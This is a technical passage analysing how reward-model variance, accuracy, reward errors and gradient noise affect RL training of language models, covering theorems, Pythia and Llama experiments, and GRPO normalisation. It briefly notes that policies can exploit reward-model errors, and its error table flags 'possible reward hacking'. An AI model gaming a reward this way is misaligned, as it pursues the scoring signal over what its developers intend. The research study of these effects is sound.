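A small gradient at the start does not by itself prove that training will be slow, because the policy might soon reach steeper ground. The first theorem of Razin and colleagues rules this out. It applies to any policy that generates tokens through a softmax, which includes language models. It assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients, and a vanishingly small step size, so that training becomes a continuous movement along the gradient. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward for some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

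$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\overline{\mathrm{Var}}^{\,1/3}},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, and $J$ now covers the whole period up to $t_\gamma$. Without a KL penalty, the term containing $\lambda$ drops out. The variance comes from the reward model, but the reward whose rise we are timing can be any reward at all, including the ground truth. If the reward model gives the policy almost no gradient, the policy barely moves, and nothing that depends on the policy can change much.

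The key step is to prove that the reward variance cannot grow quickly from a low starting point. Its growth rate is at most $24L^2J^2$ times the variance raised to the power $4/3$, so a flat region stays flat for a long time.

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues proved a stronger version with exponent $-1/2$, so the same reduction makes the minimum time 32 times longer. Substituting the Cauchy–Schwarz bound into their proof gives $-1/2$ for language models as well.

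These formulas are useful for their scaling, but they don't predict actual training times. For outputs of 512 tokens, $8L^2$ is about two million, so the bound allows much faster improvement than anyone would see. Razin and colleagues also note that $J$ could grow during training and offset a low variance, although their experiments suggest it does not.

### Prompts that drop out of training

In practice, reward variance may be adequate on average but close to zero for many individual prompts. An optimiser such as Adam does not correct this. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little variance still contributes little to the update compared with the others. PPO has the same weakness, because its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration.

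In their 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older language models GPT-2 and T5. Three of the datasets had many prompts with near-zero reward variance and low expected reward. Most of these prompts belonged to tasks unlike the models' original training data, such as describing a table in one sentence. The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all their outputs earned the same low reward. On the two datasets with the most such prompts, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its reward was 0.48 and 0.46 for reinforcement learning, but 0.05 and 0.16 for supervised training.

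This correlation doesn't show whether the gradients were too small or the samples too few to estimate them. To separate these explanations, the team ran a second experiment on classifiers, which had few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for every training example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those chosen earlier, so almost all the probability lay on labels with the same reward. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. It succeeded on the other examples, and supervised training quickly fit both kinds. A flat objective can therefore stall training without any sampling noise, at least in small networks.

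### Perfect accuracy with arbitrarily slow learning

The second theorem relates this to accuracy. It again assumes exact gradients and a vanishing step size, and it covers only tabular policies. Razin and colleagues needed this restriction because the theorem guarantees fast learning in one case, and such guarantees are hard to prove for neural networks.

For any initial policy $\pi$ and any prompt, one can construct two reward models. The first ranks all outputs correctly but keeps their rewards within a band of width $1/T$, so its reward variance is at most $1/T^2$. Raising the true reward by $\gamma$ then takes time at least proportional to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The second gives a reward of 1 to one good output, $y^\gamma$, and low rewards to all the others, in the wrong order. It ranks correctly only pairs that include $y^\gamma$, so with 1,000 possible outputs its accuracy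 is at most 0.2%. Yet with this model the same increase in true reward takes time at most proportional to $1/\pi(y^\gamma)$, provided that the KL penalty is small enough.

The full version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies for the slow and the fast reward model, so it doesn't imply that accuracy slows learning. The main condition is that the fast model ranks $y^\gamma$ first. The theorem shows that we can infer almost nothing about the speed of learning from accuracy unless we also know how far apart the rewards are.

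The guarantee of fast learning is also weaker than it may sound. A 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 50% has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so a learning time proportional to the inverse of that probability is impractically long. Real language models avoid this problem because raising the probability of one good answer also raises that of similar answers, an effect that tabular policies lack. The first theorem extends the slow half of this one to language models, but the fast half only shows what is possible in a simplified setting.

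### The same reward model with a different policy

The third theorem shows, under the same assumptions as the second, that which reward model works better can depend on the initial policy. Take two good outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. One reward model gives $y_1$ a reward of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for $y_2$. If a policy produces $y_1$ with probability 10%, its reward variance under the first model is 0.36. If it produces $y_2$ only once in 10,000 attempts, its variance under the second is 0.0004, because nearly every output receives a reward of −1. The first reward model then improves the policy within a bounded time, while the second can take arbitrarily long. The result is reversed for a policy with the two probabilities swapped, even though both policies start with the same expected true reward.

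A change of policy can also reverse the comparison between A and B in the three-output example. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.449 and 0.001, the policy almost never produces the output that B rewards well. B's gradient comes mostly from its mistake about the other two, so the true reward falls at an initial rate of 0.0061 under B, while it still rises at 0.0006 under A. B's variance is still about 135 times A's, so the policy affects the direction of the gradient as well as its size.

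Reward variance depends on the policy, so one way to raise it is to change the policy before reinforcement learning begins. In the 2023 experiments of Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning on its own reached a training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about texts. After an initial phase of supervised training, it reached 0.54. A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples, gave 96% of the full benefit in final reward. Supervised training also teaches the task directly, so the whole gain cannot be credited to higher variance. But the number of prompts with very low variance fell sharply, and reinforcement learning added much more reward after the supervised phase than it did on its own.

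### The experiment with Pythia

To test the theory on language models, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations. They took about 41,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used 80% to train reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning. The five trained reward models described earlier differ in how many of their preference pairs came from the policy's own outputs. The team made a sixth from ArmoRM by multiplying its rewards by 0.001 on half of the reinforcement learning prompts, which preserves the ranking of outputs for each prompt.

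Reward models use different scales, so the team normalised each model's rewards. They sampled 10 outputs for each of 500 prompts, then subtracted the mean of all 5,000 rewards and divided by their standard deviation.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
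| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate with low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After this normalisation, each reward has a total variance of 1, so the variance in the table is roughly the share between outputs for the same prompt. The remainder, about three-quarters for the ground truth reward, lies between prompts and does not affect policy gradients. For the sixth reward model, half of the prompts have practically no variance, so the other half must average about 0.22 to give the overall average of 0.111. The model therefore provides something close to the ground truth reward on half of the prompts and effectively nothing on the rest.

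The team trained the policy with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a policy-gradient method that uses the rewards of the other outputs for the same prompt as the baseline. They sampled two outputs per prompt, so the size of each update depended directly on the difference between the two rewards. They trained for six epochs, where one epoch covers half of the prompts, and repeated each run three times.

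The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one epoch. On-policy and off-policy accuracy both had negative correlations with that increase. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. This fits the three-output example, where the rate of improvement depended on both the length of the gradient and its direction.

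Training on the ground truth reward also started slowly. In the first couple of epochs, a policy could gain more true reward from an imperfect reward model than from the ground truth. With longer training, the ground truth did better, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell as the policy began to exploit their errors. For a very small step of fixed length, no direction raises the true reward faster than its own gradient. The early advantage of imperfect models must therefore come from a larger or less noisy gradient, or from the path the policy takes after the first steps. Developers often train for only a few epochs, so the early phase matters in practice.

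### How far the correlation holds up

With only six reward models, a correlation of 0.83 would be compatible with true values from about 0.07 to 0.98, even if the models were a random sample. The models also vary too little to separate the two explanations. Among the five trained models, reward variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999. Only the artificial sixth model does not follow this pattern, so the negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends on it. The slow start of the ground truth reward is more natural evidence, since nobody designed ArmoRM to have low variance.

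Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives the correlations with the increase in true reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
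| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The 0.83 is by far the highest value in its column, and in the last row on-policy accuracy is a better predictor than variance. The combined measure is more consistent and fails only in the third row, where the team suggests that the trained reward models were too similar. Reward variance predicts the increase in training reward much more reliably, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. The theory predicts this, because a larger gradient makes the policy improve faster on whatever the reward model rewards.

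The last row also complicates the explanation. For that row, the team divided each reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts, which makes that average the same for every reward model. The variance measured under the original normalisation still had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in the training reward. The average variance of the rewards that the optimiser received therefore cannot explain the differences between those runs. The spread of the variance over the prompts might explain them, since one reward model gave no signal on half of the prompts.

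### Public reward models

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models to train six Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies for two epochs. ArmoRM remained the ground truth. The table shows the increase in true reward, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.017. The first row lists each reward model's score on RewardBench.

| Policy | GRM-Llama | GRM-Gemma | Tulu | RM-Gemma-2B |
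| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varies with the policy, as the third theorem suggests it can. The model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, although its lead on one of these is within the noise. For Llama-3.2-1B, the Tulu reward model was clearly best despite a much lower benchmark score. But when the team switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with the average of a group, all four reward models gave this policy about the same improvement.

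For every policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, between 64% and 68%, and for four of the six policies it produced the smallest increase in true reward.

These results limit what one can conclude from the Pythia experiment. The correlation between reward variance and the increase in true reward, calculated for each policy from the team's figures, ranges from −0.56 to 0.23. For on-policy accuracy, the correlation is positive for all six policies, from 0.28 to 0.93. Four reward models per policy is too few for any of these values to mean much alone, and RM-Gemma-2B strongly influences all of them. Still, among reward models built for actual use, variance was high enough that accuracy on the policy's own outputs seems to have mattered more.

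But low variance can occur without anyone engineering it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared language models that judge a policy's answers to science questions during training. A judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed set of test answers. After 800 training steps, though, it gave almost identical rewards to all four answers in each of the eight groups that the team examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied rewards and produced the best policy according to an outside evaluator. The team examined the rewards only late in training, when the larger judge's rewards may have saturated because its policy had already learned to satisfy it. In that case, the lack of variation could be a result of earlier learning as well as an obstacle to further learning.

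## Reward errors that speed up learning

Reward variance can also collapse because of what a policy learns first. If a policy often produces a decent answer and only rarely an excellent one, training may make the decent answer so common that almost no other answers are left to compare it with. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that, in this case, a reward model that wrongly scores the decent answer as bad can train the policy faster than the ground truth reward.

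### How a middling output attracts probability

Each logit of a tabular policy changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$, by the logit equation in the previous section. The logit of a common output whose reward is slightly above the average $V$ can therefore rise faster than that of a rare output whose reward is far above it. Since probabilities sum to 1, the rare output can become rarer even while its logit rises.

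Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) named this pull the "softmax gravity well" in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. They showed that a policy concentrated on a suboptimal output takes a long time to leave it, but they did not show when a policy would become that concentrated.

The experiment in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses five outputs and exact gradients. The best output has a true reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The policy starts with a probability of 50% on the middling output and 5%, 10% or 15% on the best one. Half of the runs optimise the true reward. The others optimise a copy that wrongly gives the middling output −1, so it correctly ranks only four of the seven pairs whose true rewards differ. The table shows the start of training for the 5% case.

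| Output | Probability | True reward | Change in logit | Wrong reward | Change in logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Middling | 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the middling output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's, and the best output immediately starts to lose probability. Under the wrong reward, only the best output is above average, so it gains probability from the start. Training on the wrong reward does lower the true reward slightly at first, because the policy loses some decent answers before it has replaced them with excellent ones.

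Optimising the true reward then gets stuck on the middling output. Once nearly all the probability is on that output, the best output's logit rises at about $0.2\,p_\star$ and the middling one's at about $1.8\,p_{\text{bad}}-0.2\,p_\star$, where $p_\star$ is the probability of the best output and $p_{\text{bad}}$ is the combined probability of the bad ones. The best output gains on the middling one only if it is more than 4.5 times as likely as all the bad outputs combined. Until then, the bad outputs keep the average reward below 0.8, so the middling output keeps gaining probability relative to the best one.

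In the solution to the equations that starts at 5%, the probability of the best output falls to about 0.02% before it begins to recover. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, the recovery takes several hundred thousand steps. With the wrong reward, the probability reaches 95% in about 200 steps.

The team's runs showed this pattern. Policies trained on the true reward stalled near the middling output, while those trained on the wrong reward moved straight to the best output. The difference in training time was larger when the best output started with a lower probability. Replacing the exact gradients with sampled ones gave similar results.

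### A plateau that appears during training

Low reward variance at the start does not explain the slow runs. In the 5% case, the initial variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the wrong one, so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would mean choosing the slower one. The variance under the true reward falls later, as the policy concentrates on the middling output, and is below 0.0002 by the time the best output is least likely.

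Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time depends on the initial variance, so it does not predict this plateau. The gradients are exact, so sampling noise is not the cause.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, a vanishing step size and no KL penalty. The outputs have orthonormal feature vectors, so the policy behaves like a tabular one. There is one best output and one middling output with a positive reward. All other outputs share a reward of zero or less. At the start, the middling output must have an above-average reward and be far more likely than the best one.

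Let $p_\star$ now be the best output's starting probability, and consider the time until the expected true reward is within some $\epsilon$ of the maximum, where $\epsilon$ is smaller than the gap between the best and middling rewards. If the wrong reward differs from the true one only by giving the middling output the lowest reward, then

$$t_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ c\,p_\star^{-14/13},\qquad t_{\text{wrong}}\ \le\ C\,p_\star^{-1},$$

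where $c$ and $C$ do not shrink or grow without limit as $p_\star$ falls. The difference between the two times can therefore be arbitrarily large.

The proof for the true reward first shows that the best output keeps losing probability until all outputs except the middling one have a combined probability of order $p_\star^{14/13}$. The gradient is at most proportional to this combined probability, so leaving the plateau takes time at least of order $p_\star^{-14/13}$. Under the wrong reward, only the best output ever has a reward above the average. The best output's probability therefore rises at a rate at least proportional to its own square, so the time needed is of order $1/p_\star$.

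The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows very slowly, increasing by a factor of only about three when the best output is made a million times rarer. The theorem's conditions are also strict. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million and the middling one above 90%. The experiment's starting points are far outside this range, so the stall is evidently more common, and can be much worse, than the theorem guarantees.

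### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The same analysis leads to five kinds of reward error. "Average" in the table means the initial policy's expected reward.

| Effect | True reward of the output | Reward it wrongly gets | Starting probability | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Low | Higher than the best output's | Any, unless negligible | Possible reward hacking |
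| Harmful | Low | Above average but below the best output's | Higher than the best output's | The policy stalls near a bad output |
| Benign | Anything but the highest | Below average | Any | The output generally attracts no probability |
| Benign | Any | Any | Very low | Little effect on training |
| Beneficial | Above average but not the highest | Low | Higher than the best output's | The policy avoids a stall |

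The second kind of harmful error is overrating a bad answer, which can slow training even when the best answer still gets the highest reward. This follows from the theorem with the two rewards swapped.

The guarantee for unlikely outputs holds only for a limited time. For a tabular policy, the team proves that errors on a set of outputs change the policy by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if the set's starting probability is below $2\epsilon/(\Delta e^{10T})$, where $\Delta$ is the largest error. With $\Delta=2$, $\epsilon=1\%$ and $T=2$, the starting probability must be below about 2 in 100 billion. With longer training, the policy may still reach a rare output whose reward is far too high.

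The beneficial kind also depends on how outputs are related. The paper represents the effect of one answer on similar ones with feature vectors $\phi(y)$ that need not be orthogonal, for which the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(r(z)-V\big)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle .$$

If the best and middling outputs have a negative inner product, every increase in the middling output's probability lowers the probability of the best one. The stall gets longer, and from some starting points the policy never reaches the best output, even though some parameters would make the policy produce it almost every time.

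If the inner product is positive, learning the middling output can help the policy learn the best one. The team proves that the true reward causes no such stall if the inner product is greater than the squared length of the middling output's vector and less than that of the best output's vector. When the two outputs are similar enough, scoring the middling one low permanently prevents the policy from favouring the best one. A middling output that helps the policy learn the best one should therefore keep its reward.

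### Ways out that keep the reward accurate

Misreporting the middling reward is not the only way to avoid the trap. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, change the update rule instead. Their method multiplies each output's contribution to the gradient by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{-\big(r(y)-V\big)\log\pi(y)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The factor is close to zero for outputs that are both rare and well below average. It thus removes most of the influence of the bad outputs, which would otherwise make the middling one look better than average.

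Mei and Osband tested their modified policy gradient on three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from a policy that gave them probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The ordinary policy gradient drifted towards the second output and took over 7,000 iterations to escape, while the modified one moved directly towards the best output. They prove that their method converges to the best policy in tabular problems, but they also give a counterexample with shared parameters in which it can settle on a worse one.

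An intermediate reward can cause the same problem even when it reflects what the designer wants. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount for a safe fallback, such as admitting that it does not know. They first tried this in a maze with a hard-to-reach exit and an easy-to-reach safe square. With a fallback reward of 0.4, two standard policy-gradient methods soon produced policies that always went to the safe square. For one of them, RLOO, every tested value from 0.3 upwards led to this collapse, 0.2 preserved some success, and at 0.1 the policy stopped using the fallback.

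RLOO learned a useful policy when the fallback reward was below the policy's current success rate. This fits the logit equation, since a fallback whose reward is below average does not gain probability. Arora and colleagues got better results by maximising a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of succeeding and of avoiding an error. The gradient of this objective does not vanish when the policy nearly always falls back.

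### An accuracy measure that ignores harmless mistakes

If some ranking errors do no harm, a benchmark should not count them. Ordinary accuracy on a prompt with one preferred response $y^+$ and several rejected responses $y_k^-$ requires $\max_k r(y_k^-)<r(y^+)$. The harm-aware accuracy proposed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* relaxes this to

$$\max_k r(y_k^-)<\max\big\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\big\},$$

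where $\bar V$ is the average reward of outputs that the initial policy produces for the prompt, estimated from ten samples. If the policy averages 0.5, a reward model that gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3 still passes, because neither response would attract probability. The result depends on the policy, so one reward model can have different harm-aware accuracies for different policies.

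To test the measure, the team trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, took ArmoRM scores as the true reward, and averaged three runs for each combination. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the increase in true reward, calculated from the team's results. Regret is the share of the best available increase lost by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

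| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary | Regret, harm-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted better for the two Llama models and made little or no difference for the others. No correlation reached 0.4, and with 13 reward models even that is compatible with no relationship. The regret figures for three of the policies depend on one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B. Harm-aware accuracy ranked it first for all three, but it was the best choice only for the two Llama models and the third worst for OLMo.

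For Qwen, the two measures are almost identical. It is a base model without instruction training, and its own outputs probably score so low that rejected responses almost never fall below the average score of those outputs.

Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made all the predictions much worse.

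Neither ordinary nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the effects of using InternLM2-1.8B as the reward model. Its ordinary accuracy on these prompts was 82.8%, and its harm-aware accuracy was between 83% and 86% for all three policies. It increased OLMo's true reward by 0.281, the most of all 13 reward models, but reduced the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.945 and that of Qwen by 0.969.

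### When partial credit helps and when it hurts

Designers can easily introduce the second harmful error in the table on purpose. If a task has two requirements, they may give half the reward for meeting one, although only answers that meet both are correct.

Suppose a policy meets an easy requirement 60% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, independently. If each requirement is worth half a point, the average reward is 0.31. About 59% of outputs meet only the easy requirement and score 0.5, while 1.2% are fully correct. In the logit equation, the partly correct group gets about 13 times as much upward push as the fully correct group. If only fully correct outputs are rewarded, the partly correct group scores below average and gets no upward push.

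The team tested this by adding two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts, such as starting the response with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 outputs per prompt. When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one if it received partial credit, but it could learn both if only outputs that followed both were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models showed the same pattern on other pairs of instructions.

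With the stricter reward, though, Qwen learned both requirements in only about half of the runs and neither in the others. Success depended on whether training happened to sample enough fully correct outputs.

Partial credit did no harm when the policy initially met both requirements about equally often. On some pairs where it initially met one requirement more often than the other, the policy still learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the stricter reward failed. The stricter reward often failed when the policy produced almost no fully correct outputs at the start. For these cases, the team cites earlier work that got better results by starting with partial credit and later rewarding only full correctness than by using the stricter reward throughout.

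## When small reward differences are lost in noise

The theorems on flat objectives assume exact gradients, but in practice developers estimate each gradient from a few sampled outputs per prompt. A larger step size can compensate if low reward variance only makes the gradient small, but if low variance also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the larger step amplifies the noise as well. Whether the SNR falls depends on why the variance is low.

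### Compression alone

With the average reward $V$ as the baseline, one sampled output $y$ gives the gradient estimate $(r(y)-V)\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ also multiplies $V$ by $c$, so it scales the estimate's mean and standard deviation by $c$ and the SNR stays the same. *SocialRL* (2026) uses this to compare the noise of two policy-gradient methods whose gradients differ in scale.

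The three-output example shows it in numbers. The probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, so $V=0.3$. For the first output's logit, the estimate is −0.15 if we sample the first output, −0.10 for the second and −0.35 for the third. The mean is −0.15 and the standard deviation 0.071, an SNR of 2.1. Reward model A, which compressed the same differences fiftyfold, gives a mean of −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. The SNR is still 2.1. (This logit is an easy case, because every sample pushes it the right way. For the third output's logit the SNR is 0.37, again with or without compression.)

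Common training methods would undo such a compression. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the root of a running average of its square, so a factor common to all gradients cancels. GRPO rescales each prompt separately. It gives output $i$ in a group of $G$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which does not change if we multiply all the rewards for that prompt by $c$. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between three popular methods to this standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update.

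*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The update then depends only on which output ranks higher, so a perfectly accurate reward model would train the policy exactly as the ground truth does, however small its reward differences.

### A noise floor

This changes if some of the noise does not shrink with the rewards. Suppose each reward includes a fresh random error, independent of the output, with standard deviation 0.1. The error adds 0.0025 to the variance of the estimate for the first logit, whether or not the rewards are compressed.

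| Rewards | Expected gradient | Standard deviation | SNR | Chance of the right sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | −0.15 | 0.071 | 2.1 | 100% |
| Compressed fiftyfold | −0.003 | 0.0014 | 2.1 | 100% |
| True, with random errors | −0.15 | 0.087 | 1.7 | 99% |
| Compressed, with random errors | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 52% |

Multiplying the last estimate by 50 restores the expected gradient to −0.15 but raises the standard deviation to 2.5. Matching the SNR of the third row would take about 830 times as many samples.

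A reward model's mistakes are not normally this kind of noise, because the model gives the same output the same reward every time. Its mistakes change the expected gradient, and sampling the same outputs again does not average them away. A reward model with typical errors of 0.1 also could not reliably rank outputs whose rewards are 0.01 apart, so if a compressed reward model is perfectly accurate, the noise must come from another source.

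One possible source of noise is a judge or checker that makes random errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) studies correct-or-incorrect rewards that sometimes flip at random. If a checker passes a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the expected gradient without GRPO's division is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With error rates of 10% and 20%, 70% of the expected gradient remains. Correcting for estimated error rates improved results by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. For a given pair of error rates, the only unbiased correction of a binary reward is to shift and stretch it, which cannot raise the SNR of a single prompt's gradient. The paper instead attributes the damage to the reward becoming weaker relative to a regularisation term of fixed strength.

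The KL penalty is such a term. With unlimited training time, the policy that maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence produces each output with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=0.05$, the best policy for the true rewards in the example produces the third output 99.98% of the time. With the compressed rewards, that falls to 13%, barely above the initial 10%. Compressing the rewards fiftyfold has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\lambda$ by 50, so neither more samples nor a better optimiser would help. Sampled estimates of the penalty also add noise once the policy moves away from its starting point.

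Other prompts in the same batch also add noise, because all prompts share the model's parameters. Suppose the batch has 32 prompts, and each of the other 31 adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.071 to the gradient of some shared parameter. Their combined noise has a standard deviation of about 0.39, while the compressed prompt's expected contribution is 0.003. Adam receives only the sum, so it cannot separate the two.

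When all reward differences shrink by the same factor, the sampling error from having few outputs in a group shrinks by that factor too, so the differences are no harder to detect against it. Small groups do cause trouble when good outputs are so rare that reward variance is low.

### What GRPO's division does to noisy prompts

Because GRPO rescales each prompt separately, it can prevent a prompt whose rewards are close together from being drowned out by the others. But it rescales real and random differences in reward alike. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies the training of language-model agents, proves that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards raises the minimum variance of its gradient estimate in inverse proportion to the variance of those rewards, other things being equal.

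In the example with random errors, if groups are large enough to measure the standard deviation well, GRPO divides the true rewards by 0.35 and the compressed ones by 0.10. Before the division, the compressed prompt contributes less noise than the uncompressed one (0.050 against 0.087). Afterwards, it contributes twice as much noise and about a fourteenth as much signal, so it disturbs the update more when both prompts are in the same batch.

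*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by modelling the reward as true utility plus noise. The division helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together. With a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's answers. Removing the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

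*BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025) reports results that agree with the last point. On four mathematics benchmarks with binary rewards, REINFORCE with a baseline averaged 38.9 and GRPO 38.4 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and both averaged 47.1 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method, which adapts the divisor to the spread of pass rates across prompts, averaged 39.5 and 48.0. The theorem behind it concerns minimising the variance of the gradient estimate, which is not the same as maximising the SNR.

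The division can also magnify a small reward that designers added on purpose. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), training collapsed when agents playing a text game of household tasks earned 10 points for success and a far smaller bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When all four attempts in a group fail, their rewards differ almost only in the bonus, and the division makes those differences count about as much as the difference between success and failure.

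### The rescaling test of Razin and colleagues

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues compressed the perfectly accurate reward model by multiplying its rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They report that changing this factor or the share of prompts did not significantly alter the trends. Changing the learning rate or the weight of the KL penalty, within limits, did not significantly alter them either.

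They compressed the rewards for only some of the prompts. If they had compressed all the rewards equally, their normalisation across all prompts would have cancelled the effect exactly, and even without that normalisation, Adam, which they also used, would have cancelled most of it. Neither step can restore the balance between compressed and uncompressed prompts, and RLOO, their training method, does not correct it by dividing by each group's standard deviation.

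On the compressed prompts, two sampled outputs typically differed in reward by about 0.0005. With $\lambda=0.05$, the KL penalty outweighs such a difference once training has changed the log-probability of one output by 0.01 more than that of the other. These prompts produced almost no gradient of their own, the penalty on them was about a thousand times stronger relative to the reward differences, and their updates were shared with prompts whose noise had not shrunk. The slow training is therefore consistent with both flatness and noise, and the experiment cannot separate them.

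Running GRPO on the same six reward models would have helped, since it would restore the compressed prompts to full weight. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the four public reward models, on three policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest reward variance, again produced the largest increase in its own reward on all three, even if we measure each increase in units of the reward model's standard deviation within prompts. Standard GRPO removes differences of scale, so the high variance probably accompanied some other property, such as a preference that the policies could easily learn to satisfy.

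### Rare successes

Reward variance can also be low because nearly every output fails. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers correctly. At $p=0.01$ the variance is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at $p=0.5$.

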